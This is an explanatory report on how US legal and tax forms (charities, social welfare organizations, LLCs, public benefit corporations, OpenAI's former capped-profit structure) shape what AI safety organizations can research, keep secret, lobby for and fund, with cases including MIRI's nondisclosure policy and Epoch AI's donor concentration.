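# How legal form shapes what AI safety organizations can research and advocate

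## The legal forms and the rules that separate them

AI safety organizations study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, test those systems for dangerous behavior, or press companies and governments to reduce the danger. Most operate in the United States, where they take several legal forms. Many are charities or projects inside a larger charity. Some are advocacy nonprofits, and some are companies with a public purpose in their charters. OpenAI operated for six years as a company that capped its investors' returns.

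An organization's legal form affects whether donations are tax-deductible, whether investors can buy a stake, how much the staff may lobby, and who can replace the leadership. Legal form rarely determines these things alone. Two charities can have very different policies on whose money they accept, and one group can run a charity, an advocacy nonprofit and a company side by side.

### Entity and tax status

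"Legal form" covers two decisions that people often treat as one. Founders choose an entity under state law, such as a nonprofit corporation, a limited liability company (LLC) or a business corporation. The entity also has a federal tax status. It either pays income tax or is exempt under one of about thirty headings in section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code. The two headings that matter here are section 501(c)(3), which covers charities, and section 501(c)(4), which covers what the law calls social welfare organizations, which can lobby much more freely than charities can.

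The IRS, the federal tax agency, uses "nonprofit" to describe how an organization incorporates under state law and "tax exempt" for a status that the agency itself grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that state definitions of a nonprofit vary. A group can therefore be a nonprofit in its home state and still fail the federal test. A new charity must generally apply to the IRS for tax-exempt status and wait for an answer, while a social welfare organization only has to notify the agency within 60 days of forming.

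Most of the limits described in later sections come from an organization's tax status. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) recounts the Supreme Court case that established the reason. The IRS had refused charity status to Taxation With Representation because it planned to lobby heavily, and the group argued that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. In 1983 the Court ruled against the group, reasoning that Congress had not stopped it from speaking but had only declined to subsidize its lobbying through tax breaks. These limits do not apply to a company that pays its taxes and takes no tax-deductible gifts, because it receives no such subsidy.

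The LLC is the clearest example of a legal entity that can have different tax statuses, because state law creates it but federal tax law has no single category for it. Under the rules in the IRS's *Standards for Section 501(c)(3) Status of Limited Liability Companies* (2021), an LLC with one owner is by default "disregarded", meaning the IRS treats its activities as those of a branch of the owner. If that owner is a charity, the LLC's lobbying therefore counts as the charity's. An LLC with two or more owners is treated as a partnership for tax purposes unless it elects to be treated as a corporation.

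An LLC can also obtain charity status of its own, but only if every member is a 501(c)(3) organization or a government body and the governing documents commit the assets to charitable purposes even after the LLC dissolves. Charities mostly use LLCs as subsidiaries, to contain the liability from one activity, try out a project or run something with less formal governance, according to Venable's *IRS Issues More Definitive Standards* (2021), a law firm's note on the same rules.

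### The ban on distributing profits

A nonprofit may take in more than it spends, but it may not hand the surplus to the people who control it. State nonprofit law generally includes this rule, and federal tax law also prohibits charities and social welfare organizations from letting any part of their net earnings benefit a "private shareholder or individual". Lawyers call a breach private inurement.

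The rule against inurement covers more than dividends. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) lists loans on generous terms, inflated rent, personal use of the organization's property and unreasonable pay among the possible breaches. The rule applies to insiders, meaning anyone with enough influence over the organization, whether or not they hold a post there. A charity can lose its exemption over any amount of inurement. A related rule against "private benefit" also covers outsiders, but it allows benefits that are incidental to the charitable work.

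Revocation is a drastic penalty, so Congress added a milder one in 1996. An insider who takes more from a public charity than they give in return owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't correct the transaction in time. A manager who knowingly took part owes 10%, up to $20,000 per transaction. Private foundations, which are 501(c)(3) organizations with one or a few funders, face stricter rules that tax most dealings with insiders even at a fair price. Both sets of rules allow competitive salaries, but an exempt organization generally owes a 21% tax on the part of a covered employee's pay above $1 million, which may matter for a group that competes with AI companies for staff.

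Because of the ban, a nonprofit has no shares to sell. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that this puts a nonprofit at a big disadvantage in building advanced AI, which takes more capital than donors are likely to give. The argument is weaker for a group of thirty researchers who mainly need salaries, unless they want to build a product and hire quickly.

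The ban also covers property that a nonprofit transfers to a company started by its departing staff. When Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates AI models for extreme risks, became a company, it hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property and paid the nonprofit side that price. Transferring the property for free to a company with private owners could have counted as a benefit that the law forbids.

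The ban does not limit how much a nonprofit can own. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, became the largest US charity, with $167 billion, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### Six forms and an example of each

A public charity is a 501(c)(3) organization supported by a broad public or by other charities. The law presumes that every 501(c)(3) is a private foundation until it shows that it qualifies as a public charity. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, is a 501(c)(3) funded by many foundations and individuals. It accepts free use of AI companies' models for its research but has taken no funding from them, a policy of its own that charity law does not require.

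A sponsored project has no tax exemption of its own. It operates under a charity, called its fiscal sponsor, which receives its grants and is legally responsible for it. This arrangement suits a team that wants to start work before setting up its own administration. Apollo Research was a sponsored project until it left its sponsor in January 2026.

Groups that mainly work to change the law tend to want 501(c)(4) status, which is for social welfare organizations. Gifts to these organizations are generally not deductible, but they may lobby without limit in pursuit of their purpose, and Chung notes that lobbying can be their only activity. They may also support or oppose candidates, as long as this is not their primary activity. Those that lobby cannot receive federal grants or loans. A charity that loses its exemption for lobbying too much cannot then become a 501(c)(4), which is a good reason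 to set up a separate one early. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a sister 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored a California bill on AI safety in 2024.

The owners of an LLC, who can be people, companies or a charity, largely decide how it works. Their operating agreement sets out who manages the company, who receives its profits and what it is for. OpenAI took investors' money through a Delaware LLC that its nonprofit's board ultimately controlled, then converted that LLC into a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

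A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit and whose directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' returns. It pays tax like any other company. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) points out that people often confuse PBCs with "B Corps". A B Corp is a company of any legal form that has been certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit. Apollo Research has been a PBC since January 2026. It has sold a stake to investors to build monitoring products, and it still expects philanthropy to pay for its governance work and some of its research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also a PBC.

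No statute defines the capped-profit company. OpenAI created one in 2019 through its investors' terms, which limited their returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and gave everything above that to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The size of the cap was not transparent, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. This made it hard for outsiders to judge how much money would ever go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it became a public benefit corporation (PBC).

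The table compares the six legal forms under US federal tax law and, for the PBC, Delaware law. Campaign finance and lobbying registration laws also apply to all six.

| Form | Who may fund it | Limits on lobbying | Limits on election work | What it must publish | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Any donor, with a tax deduction; support must be broad | No "substantial part" of its activities, or a spending formula if it so elects | No support for or opposition to candidates | Exemption application and three years of annual returns, without donors' names | A board that usually picks its own successors |
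| Sponsored project | Donors to the sponsor, with a tax deduction | Shares the sponsor's limit | Same ban as the sponsor | Nothing separate; the sponsor files the return | The sponsor, in law; the project's staff, day to day |
| Social welfare organization | Any donor, generally without a deduction; no federal grants if it lobbies | None, if the lobbying serves its purpose | Allowed, but not as its primary activity | Annual returns, without donors' names | Its board |
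| LLC | Its owners, lenders and customers | None, unless a charity is the sole owner | None in tax law, unless a charity is the sole owner | Nothing under the exemption rules | Its owners, or managers they appoint |
| PBC | Investors, lenders and customers; some grants | None in tax law | None in tax law | A report to shareholders every two years; public only if its charter or bylaws require it | A board answerable to shareholders, or to holders of special shares |
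| Capped-profit company (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | Investors, up to the cap | None on the company; its nonprofit parent keeps a charity's limits | None on the company; its parent keeps a charity's ban | Nothing because of its form; its parent files a return | The nonprofit parent's board |

Anyone judging an organization from outside depends on what it publishes about its donors. A charity tells the IRS the names of its large donors, generally those who give $5,000 or more in a year, but the public copy of a public charity's return omits the names. A social welfare organization reports only the amounts, though it must keep the names on file in case the IRS asks for them. Some groups choose to disclose more. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, names its donors of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page, including the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which made a $22.7 million grant in October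 2026.

The PBC form also leaves open who controls the company. Shareholders normally elect the directors, but a charter can give that power to one class of shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds such a class and would keep control of the board even if it sold its 26% stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). A donor or job applicant who wants to know who runs a PBC would therefore need to read its charter.

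In Britain, the nearest equivalent of a public charity is a registered charity. A non-charitable company limited by guarantee can do the work of a social welfare organization, and an ordinary private company corresponds to the LLC. The closest match for both the PBC and the capped-profit company is the community interest company, which has its own regulator, an asset lock and limits on dividends.

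### Who can enforce the purpose

A stated mission is worth more if someone can enforce it in court. For a nonprofit, that is chiefly the state attorney general, the principal regulator of charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this authority to attach conditions to OpenAI's conversion. The Grunin Center suspects that their scrutiny owed as much to OpenAI's size and visibility as to any system of enforcement, and warns that smaller companies could drift from their missions without attracting such attention. That worry seems to apply to small charities too, because an attorney general's office has limited staff and is unlikely to prioritize an AI safety group with a budget of a few million dollars.

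The IRS enforces the conditions of the exemption. It can act if a charity enriches its director or endorses a candidate, but it isn't responsible for judging whether the charity's research still makes anyone safer. According to the Congressional Research Service, anyone can file a complaint with the IRS, but confidentiality rules prevent the agency from revealing whether it followed up. Suing to challenge another organization's exemption is close to impossible, because since 1976 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to show a direct personal injury that a court ruling would probably remedy.

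A nonprofit has no shareholders to step in. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a board that appoints its own successors can resist pressure for profit, but can also drift from its mission or serve itself, with few people able to object. By contrast, the sponsor of a sponsored project has a strong reason to police it, because the sponsor's own tax exemption is at stake.

It is up to a PBC's shareholders to enforce its purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, shareholders can sue over how the board balances profit and public benefit only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. The public purpose may reduce the returns of the investors who can sue, so few of them seem likely to sue to make the board give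 it more weight. It is also hard to find out which companies are PBCs. The Grunin Center could not find a comprehensive public list for Delaware, where it expects a large share of them to be.

An LLC with private owners is bound to its purpose only to the extent its operating agreement requires, and the owners can generally agree to change that purpose. The law is less clear for LLCs with charitable purposes. In 2021 the IRS was still asking state officials whether their charity laws protect the assets of such an LLC as fully as those of a nonprofit corporation.

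A company can also give up its public purpose without many people noticing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. It made no announcement, and a year later it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation.

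## What research a charity may do and what it may keep secret

Tax law puts almost no limit on the subjects a charity may study. A 501(c)(3) organization can investigate deception in language models, the theory of rational agents or the history of arms control. The law's limits on research depend on who benefits from it, and they matter most when a company pays for the work or the results stay private.

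The main rules are in Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1, printed in the 2019 federal code as the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019). It lists the purposes that qualify for charity status, including scientific, educational and charitable purposes and "testing for public safety". An organization must pursue one or more of these "exclusively", which means that its main activities must serve an exempt purpose and no more than an insubstantial part may serve anything else. A group that applies under the wrong heading can still qualify under another. For example, the advancement of science also counts as a charitable purpose. Under every heading, the organization must serve a public rather than a private interest.

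### When research serves the public interest

There is no official definition of "scientific". The legal treatise *Scientific Organizations* finds none in the tax code, the regulations or the IRS's published rulings, and the IRS concedes in its *Audit Technique Guide* that the term "is not easily defined". The regulation instead sets out when research is in the public interest. Research can meet that standard in any of these ways:

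- The results are available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.
- The researchers do the work for the US government, a state or a local government.
- The research aims to benefit the public. The IRS gives four examples: helping to educate university students, obtaining information that is then published, looking for a cure for a disease, and attracting industry to a region.

The research can be basic or applied. Publishing the results is the simplest way to qualify, but the text does not strictly require it. There is no publication condition on work for a government or on the text's example of finding a cure for a disease. The government route covers only American governments, so a contract with Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, would have to qualify another way.

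An organization cannot qualify as scientific if it does research only for its creators and they are not charities themselves. For example, a nonprofit lab set up by an AI company to work solely on the company's problems could not expect to qualify. An organization also cannot qualify if it keeps control of "more than an insubstantial portion" of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and does not make them available to the public. A charity may grant one company an exclusive license only if that is the only practical way to get the invention to the public.

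Research that a company pays for can still be in the public interest, even if the company ends up owning the patents. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) compares two sets of contracts at the same research charity. Under the first, the charity published its results promptly, waiting only long enough for the sponsor to apply for patents, and the IRS accepted this as research in the public interest. Under the second, the charity agreed to withhold results, or delay them much longer, because the sponsor wanted secrecy for business reasons, and the IRS treated that work as an unrelated business. For its research to qualify, a charity has to publish substantially all the information that would be useful to the interested public, and a patent filing alone is not enough.

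The IRS has applied the same reasoning to a charity that developed a method for a corporate sponsor. The charity kept its exemption, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS says research charity will keep its tax exemption*. It had published two papers on the work in publicly available journals, and the IRS saw no sign of unreasonable delay.

### Ordinary testing and testing for public safety

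Scientific research does not include work that companies ordinarily do in the course of business, such as "the ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products". This is probably because a company has to do this testing anyway to sell its product. A charity that did it would be supplying a business service with a tax subsidy.

Skilled work can still count as ordinary testing. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS refused charity status to a nonprofit that mainly ran clinical drug trials for pharmaceutical companies, because such trials are a normal part of the drug business. It ruled similarly on a multiple sclerosis group in *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017). About 80% of the group's activity was trials for drug companies, which controlled the study protocols, the data and the timing of publication. The group also shared staff, space and directors with a for-profit medical practice,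 so the sponsors' control was not the only problem.

The exclusion can also affect a group that builds tools for other researchers. In *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), the IRS turned down an organization that offered a software platform for research. The agency regarded designing and distributing the software as routine product development and objected that users, including commercial laboratories, could keep their results private. Such letters bind only the applicant, but they show how IRS staff reason.

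No published ruling applies the exclusion to AI, and applying it is difficult because what is "ordinary" changes over time. Testing a model for dangerous abilities was once an experiment, but AI companies now do it routinely before a release. Inventing a new test for deception still looks like research, while running an existing test on a new model for the company that built it looks more like product inspection.

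An evaluator might try to qualify under "testing for public safety" instead. Under the regulation, this includes testing consumer products, such as electrical goods, to see whether they are safe for the general public. A chatbot used by millions could plausibly count as a consumer product, but an unreleased model is a harder case. The drug-testing nonprofit did not qualify under this heading either, although drug trials partly test for safety.

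An organization with this status pays no tax on its exempt activities, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts, which is a serious drawback. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Not All Tax-Exempt Organizations Are Entitled to Deductible Gifts* explains that the tax code's list of organizations that can receive deductible gifts leaves out those that test for public safety. The IRS does not class such testers as private foundations, so they avoid the stricter rules for foundations. An evaluator funded by fees might accept these terms, but one that depends on individual donors would do better to qualify as scientific, educational or charitable.

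### Private benefit and income from business

The IRS regulation illustrates the ban on private benefit with an art museum that sells works by unknown local artists and gives them 90% of the price. The museum promotes the arts, and its trustees have no connection to the artists, but it still violates the ban because the benefit to the artists is too large to be incidental.

In another example, a charity teaches a training program licensed from a company that its president owns. The company sets the tuition, and if the license ends, the company gets any new course materials for free. The charity fails the test even if the royalties it pays are reasonable. AI safety founders might consider a similar arrangement, in which a charity exists mainly to run evaluations on its founder's commercial software and hands every improvement back to the founder's company. That charity would have much the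 same problem.

A charity's research can produce some private gain without endangering its status. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 69-526* (1969) accepted a research organization created by physicians and did not treat the prestige they gained from its published work as a private interest. AI safety researchers who become well known through a charity's papers should be fine for the same reason. A published safety technique may also make AI companies' products more valuable, but any company can use it. The argument that this benefit is incidental is much weaker if only one company receives the technique.

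A charity can run a business, even a substantial one, if the business furthers its exempt purpose. Profit from an unrelated business is generally taxable, and a charity whose primary purpose is to run such a business loses its exemption. Some research income is exempt from this tax. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 54-73* (1954) lists research by universities and hospitals, research for governments in the United States, and research by organizations that mainly do fundamental work. A university lab may therefore have a tax advantage over an independent charity doing the same applied research for a company.

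### Hiring without equity

A charity may pay competitive salaries, but it has no shares to offer. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another exempt purpose or to a government, so its staff cannot expect a payout from a sale. An AI company can offer a researcher a high salary and stock that may multiply in value. To match that offer, a charity would have to pay the whole difference in cash.

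To assess AI companies' safety arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work at those companies. It said in a fundraising appeal that the "skyrocketing" pay there limits its recruiting to some degree. The obstacle it described was a shortage of donations, not a legal limit on salaries. The law does make very high salaries more expensive. A charity that paid a covered employee $1.5 million would owe another $105,000 under the 21% tax on pay above $1 million.

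Boards that pay this much also need to watch for improper payments. In one of the regulation's examples, a founder spends a charity's money on personal expenses. Some board members know but nobody acts, and the charity loses its exemption. In another, a chief executive's company buys a building from the charity for far less than it is worth. The board discovers this before the IRS does, fires the executive, hires lawyers to recover the money and tightens its procedures, and the charity keeps its exemption.

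### Three invented projects

Suppose a charity writes 2,000 test questions that measure how often AI models lie about their own actions. It publishes a paper, the code and 1,800 of the questions, and keeps 200 private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This is clearly scientific research in the public interest. AI companies will use the benchmark to improve their products, but anyone else can use it too. No ruling deals with private test questions. The legal risk of withholding them seems small, because they are only a tenth of the total and are kept private so that the measurements stay accurate. The risk would grow if the charity charged companies to score their models on the private questions, because that would look more like a testing service.

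In the second project, a developer pays the charity $400,000 to find out whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks. The project's legal status depends heavily on the contract. If the developer picks the tests, owns the data and decides whether anyone sees the results, the charity is in much the same position as the multiple sclerosis group. If the charity designs new tests and promptly publishes a full report, the work looks like the sponsored research that the IRS accepted in 1976, even if the developer owns any resulting patents.

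Most real contracts would probably fall between these two. One might let the developer remove confidential details and hold the report until the model's launch. The IRS allows a delay to secure patents or other ownership rights, but not a significant delay that lets a sponsor control the timing of disclosure for business reasons. A wait of a few weeks might not count as significant, but a year probably would. It is also unclear how much the developer could remove before the report no longer contained "substantially all" the useful information.

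If one contract failed the test and the work cost $300,000, the charity would owe about $21,000 in tax on its $100,000 profit. But its exemption would be at risk if such contracts became its main activity. Working for free would remove the taxable income, but ordinary testing would still not count as research.

In the third project, a charity studying the safeguards on freely downloadable models finds a cheap way to remove them from almost any such model. It publishes a warning but explains the method only to the affected developers. The 1976 ruling concerned secrets kept for a sponsor's business reasons, so it is not a close match. The charity could argue that its research was directed toward benefiting the public and that publishing the method would harm the public. One withheld method among many published papers is also unlikely to be more than an insubstantial portion of its results.

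Still, the IRS regulation does not list danger as a reason for secrecy, and sharing a result only with selected developers does not make it available "on a nondiscriminatory basis". A charity in this position would have a stronger case if its own board made the decision, recorded the reasons and published whatever it safely could. If it had done the research under a contract with a US agency, it would not need to rely on publication.

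### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, is a charity that has long studied how to keep smarter-than-human AI under control. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

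Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was looking for basic theory about how to build AI that people can understand and direct, and he thought the same theory might help others build more powerful AI sooner. It was hard to tell in advance which ideas would do this. Researchers who expected to publish were also avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI also wanted to spend its time on research instead of explaining half-formed ideas that few outsiders would use.

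Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that the work deserved support. He also acknowledged that people naturally expect a nonprofit to do good by publishing, but he didn't think publishing was the best way for MIRI to serve its mission.

The policy is hard to reconcile with the regulation. MIRI was not publishing most of its results, so the unpublished research would have to qualify as directed toward benefiting the public. The rule against keeping control of processes and formulae is a harder problem. MIRI was writing software and looking for new optimization methods, and it planned to keep most of what it found private. If an unpublished algorithm is a "process", a strict reading could disqualify MIRI as a scientific organization. MIRI could reasonably reply that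 the rule seems aimed at groups that hoard inventions for private advantage, and that it was not selling anything. It also still published some work, and could have argued that it qualified under the charitable or educational headings.

No court, IRS ruling or lawyer's commentary appears to have addressed a policy like this one. MIRI still described itself as a 501(c)(3) more than five years after adopting its policy, but that is only weak evidence that the policy was lawful, because the IRS examines few charities and its silence is not approval. The IRS published a guide to scientific organizations in 2022, but Freeman Law's *Yeah, Science! IRS Issues Guidance Section 501 (c)(3) Scientific Organizations* notes that nobody can rely on the guide as a statement of the law, under the guide's own terms.

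In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and some of its staff were leaving. He did not know whether the project failed because of the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the problem. Outsiders cannot judge either, since they never saw the work. MIRI still kept most of its other research secret by default, but it did publish some, including new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning under uncertainty.

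MIRI continued to receive money from large donors despite its secrecy. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and about $2 million from others. Smaller donors may find secrecy harder to accept. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one commenter argued that withholding work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no full list of its outputs and budget because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee thought the failed research push had been the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing.

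Nondisclosure mattered less as MIRI moved away from technical research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that it had made policy and public communication its top priorities in 2023. By autumn 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos and campaigning publicly about the risk of extinction from AI. Bourgon wrote that MIRI's status as a 501(c)(3) charity somewhat limited its policy work, and that it worked closely with organizations that were freer to advocate.

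## Whose money each form can take

A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it depends on gifts, grants and fees. A charity that relies on one or two private donors can become a private foundation for tax purposes, which makes it harder to fund and largely stops it from lobbying. This is a risk for AI safety groups because a single grantmaker can supply most of a group's money.

### The public support test

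Schools, hospitals and churches count as public charities automatically. A research or policy group usually has to pass the public support test, which is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the charity's support over five years, meaning the current tax year and the four before it. Support includes gifts, grants and investment income, but generally not fees for the charity's own exempt work.
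2. Count money from US federal, state and local governments in full. Do the same for gifts from other publicly supported charities, unless a donor earmarked the money for this charity.
3. Count each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support. A donor, their close family and companies in which they hold a large stake count as one donor.
4. Divide the amount counted by total support. The charity passes if the result is at least one-third.

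Because of the 2% cap, a charity funded only by large private donors needs at least 17 of them to pass the test. A pass covers the year tested and the following year. A new charity is not tested until its sixth year, and before then it only has to show that it can reasonably expect to attract broad support.

A charity that gets less than one-third of its support from the public can still try to qualify under the "facts and circumstances" test. At least 10% of its support must be public, and it must keep trying to attract more. The IRS then looks at the charity as a whole, and the lower the percentage of public support, the stronger the other evidence must be. Some of the factors suit AI safety research well. The IRS gives credit for a board of experts in the field and for studies that universities or the public widely use, and it considers whether the subject appeals to few people.

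In one of the regulation's examples, an orchestra passes with 27% public support, although two donors of $200,000 each supplied most of its contributions. In another, a public garden with a large endowment from a single donor fails with 5%. The garden is free and popular and has an independent board, but those facts don't count when public support is below 10%.

Charities funded mainly by fees use a different test, which counts both fees and gifts. It would do little to help an evaluator with a handful of AI companies as clients, because fees from any one customer count only up to $5,000 or 1% of the year's support, whichever is greater. Gifts from major donors do not count at all.

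### A charity with one large funder

Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years. One private foundation gives $8 million, a second gives $1 million, and small donors give the remaining $1 million. The 2% cap is $200,000, so only that much from each foundation counts as public support. None of the small donors reaches the cap, so their gifts count in full. The table compares this case with one where the $8 million comes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants.

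| Source | Amount given | Counted if the $8m comes directly from a foundation | Counted if the $8m comes through a donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest funder | $8m | $0.2m | $8m |
| Second foundation | $1m | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Small donors | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Total | $10m | $1.4m (14%) | $9.2m (92%) |

At 14%, the charity fails the main test but can still try the fallback. A larger grant from its main funder would worsen its position. If the first foundation gave $20 million, total support would be $22 million and the cap would be $440,000. Public support would be $1.88 million, or 8.5%, and the charity would fail both tests even though it had lost no donors.

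A charity can sometimes leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation. The grant must come from a disinterested donor attracted by the charity's public support, and it must be unexpectedly large and big enough to threaten the charity's status. If the $8 million qualified, the charity would have $2 million of support and a cap of $40,000. Its public support would then be 52%, as long as no small donor gave more than the cap. A one-time bequest might well qualify, but a grant that the same foundation renews every two years probably would not, because the charity would expect it.

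### Gifts through donor-advised funds

A donor takes a tax deduction when putting money into a donor-advised fund. The charity that runs the fund, called its sponsor, then legally owns the money, and the donor can only advise on its use. Most sponsors are publicly supported charities, so their grants ordinarily count in full as public support, as the IRS acknowledged in *Notice 2017-73* (2017). The law firm Adler & Colvin's *IRS Provides Some Limited Guidance on Donor Advised Funds* gives the extreme example of a charity with one donor, which is a private foundation if the donor gives directly but a public charity if the donor gives everything through a donor-advised fund.

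The IRS wrote in the notice that some donors and charities were using sponsors as intermediaries to get around the 2% cap. It was considering three changes:

- A charity would treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from the donor who put the money in.
- It would treat all anonymous gifts as coming from one person.
- It could count a sponsor's grant in full only if the sponsor stated that the money did not come from a donor-advised fund, or that no donor had advised the grant.

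These changes would return the invented charity to 14%. The IRS argued that they would better reflect how broad a charity's support is, and it's hard to disagree when one person chose to give the $8 million. The argument for the present rule is that the sponsor owns the money and can refuse the donor's advice. The changes would also add work for charities, which would have to ask sponsors where each grant came from.

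None of the three has become law. Taxpayers can rely only on a separate part of the notice, which covers donors' pledges. The proposed rules in the IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Distributions From Donor Advised Funds Under Section 4966* (2023) cover improper payments from donor advised funds, not public support. According to KPMG's *IRS Priority Guidance Plan for 2025-2026* (2025), the government dropped the public support project from its list of planned tax guidance in 2025. The following year's plan, summarized in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026), has an item on "certain donor advised fund arrangements" but does not appear to revive the project.

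As of late 2026, grants from donor-advised funds still count in full toward a charity's public support. A charity that depends on them would be wise to also calculate its support with those grants not counted in full, because a future rule could make it fail a public support test it now passes comfortably.

### What failing the test costs

A charity that fails both the one-third test and the fallback for two years in a row becomes a private foundation. It keeps its 501(c)(3) exemption, but it must file a different annual return and pay a 1.39% tax on its net investment income. From the following year, all other private foundation rules also apply, including strict limits on dealings with insiders.

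For a policy group, the worst consequence is probably the tax on lobbying. According to Chung, a private foundation owes 20% of anything it spends on lobbying, plus another 100% if it does not correct the spending in time. A manager who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe 5%, up to $10,000.

Donors also face a lower limit on deductions for gifts to most private foundations, 30% of their income compared with 50% or more for public charities. These figures come from the pre-2026 version of the tax code in Bradford Tax Institute's *IRC Section 170e*, and the 30% limit still applies. The difference can be much larger for an AI company employee who donates shares before the company goes public. If the shares cost the employee $10,000 and are now worth $1 million, giving them to a public charity could produce a deduction of up to $1 million, while giving them to most private foundations would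 produce one of only $10,000.

A research group that loses public charity status but spends its money on its own projects may be able to keep the more generous deduction limits for its donors by qualifying as a "private operating foundation". The tax on lobbying still applies. Returning to public charity status generally requires meeting the public support rules for five more years.

### What private foundations may fund

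A private foundation can fund a public charity with little paperwork, even one that lobbies. But it can't earmark a grant for lobbying, even through an oral understanding. If it does, it owes the same 20% tax as it would for lobbying directly.

General support is the safest kind of grant for a foundation to make, because the charity decides how to spend it. A foundation can also fund a specific project that includes some lobbying, as long as its grant is no larger than the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. For example, if a charity plans a $1 million project on AI legislation, with $150,000 for lobbying, a foundation can give up to $850,000. The charity has to find the lobbying money elsewhere, which makes unrestricted gifts from individuals especially valuable to policy groups.

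A private foundation takes on extra duties, known as expenditure responsibility, when it makes grants to companies, social welfare organizations or other private foundations. It must look into the recipient beforehand and get a signed agreement that says how the recipient will use the money and rules out lobbying and election work. It must then collect regular reports and tell the IRS about the grant. A foundation could therefore pay a 501(c)(4) to write a public report on AI accidents, but not to campaign for a bill based on it. The government's plans for 2025–26 and 2026–27 both list new rules on expenditure responsibility under deregulation, so these duties may become lighter.

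Donor-advised funds have a similar rule. According to the IRS, the fund's sponsor owes tax on a grant to most organizations other than public charities unless the grant has a charitable purpose and the sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility. It also owes tax on any grant to an individual. An independent AI safety researcher therefore usually can't receive money directly from a donor-advised fund, though a charity could take the grant and hire the researcher. A private foundation can make research grants to individuals if the IRS has approved its selection process in advance.

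A foundation can also support a company with a program-related investment, which may be a loan, a guarantee or a purchase of shares. The investment's main purpose must be charitable, making money can't be a significant purpose, and lobbying and election work can't be purposes at all. Such investments count toward the roughly 5% of assets that most private foundations must pay out each year, but the foundation must pay out again any money it gets back.

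For example, a foundation might lend $2 million at 1% interest to a public benefit corporation that builds tools for monitoring AI systems and agrees to publish them. The foundation would have to exercise expenditure responsibility, as with a grant. The legal question is whether an investor who cared only about profit would have offered the same terms. A large profit later would not by itself disqualify the investment. But if the company could raise the money from venture investors on similar terms, the foundation would struggle to show that its investment was charitable. It could still buy shares as an ordinary endowment investment, but the purchase would not count toward the payout.

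### How concentrated the funding can be

Epoch AI's donor list, which goes back to June 2022, shows about $50.1 million in gifts. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of that, or 96%. Its October 2026 grant of $22.7 million was about ten times the total from all other listed donors. The list omits smaller gifts and the amount of one Schmidt Sciences grant, so Coefficient Giving's true share is somewhat lower.

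These figures aren't enough to calculate Epoch AI's public support, because how much of a grant counts depends on which legal entity paid it. The list marks three gifts, totaling $1.1 million, as coming from donor-advised funds, but it doesn't name the entity that paid Coefficient Giving's grants. If a public charity paid them, they could count in full.

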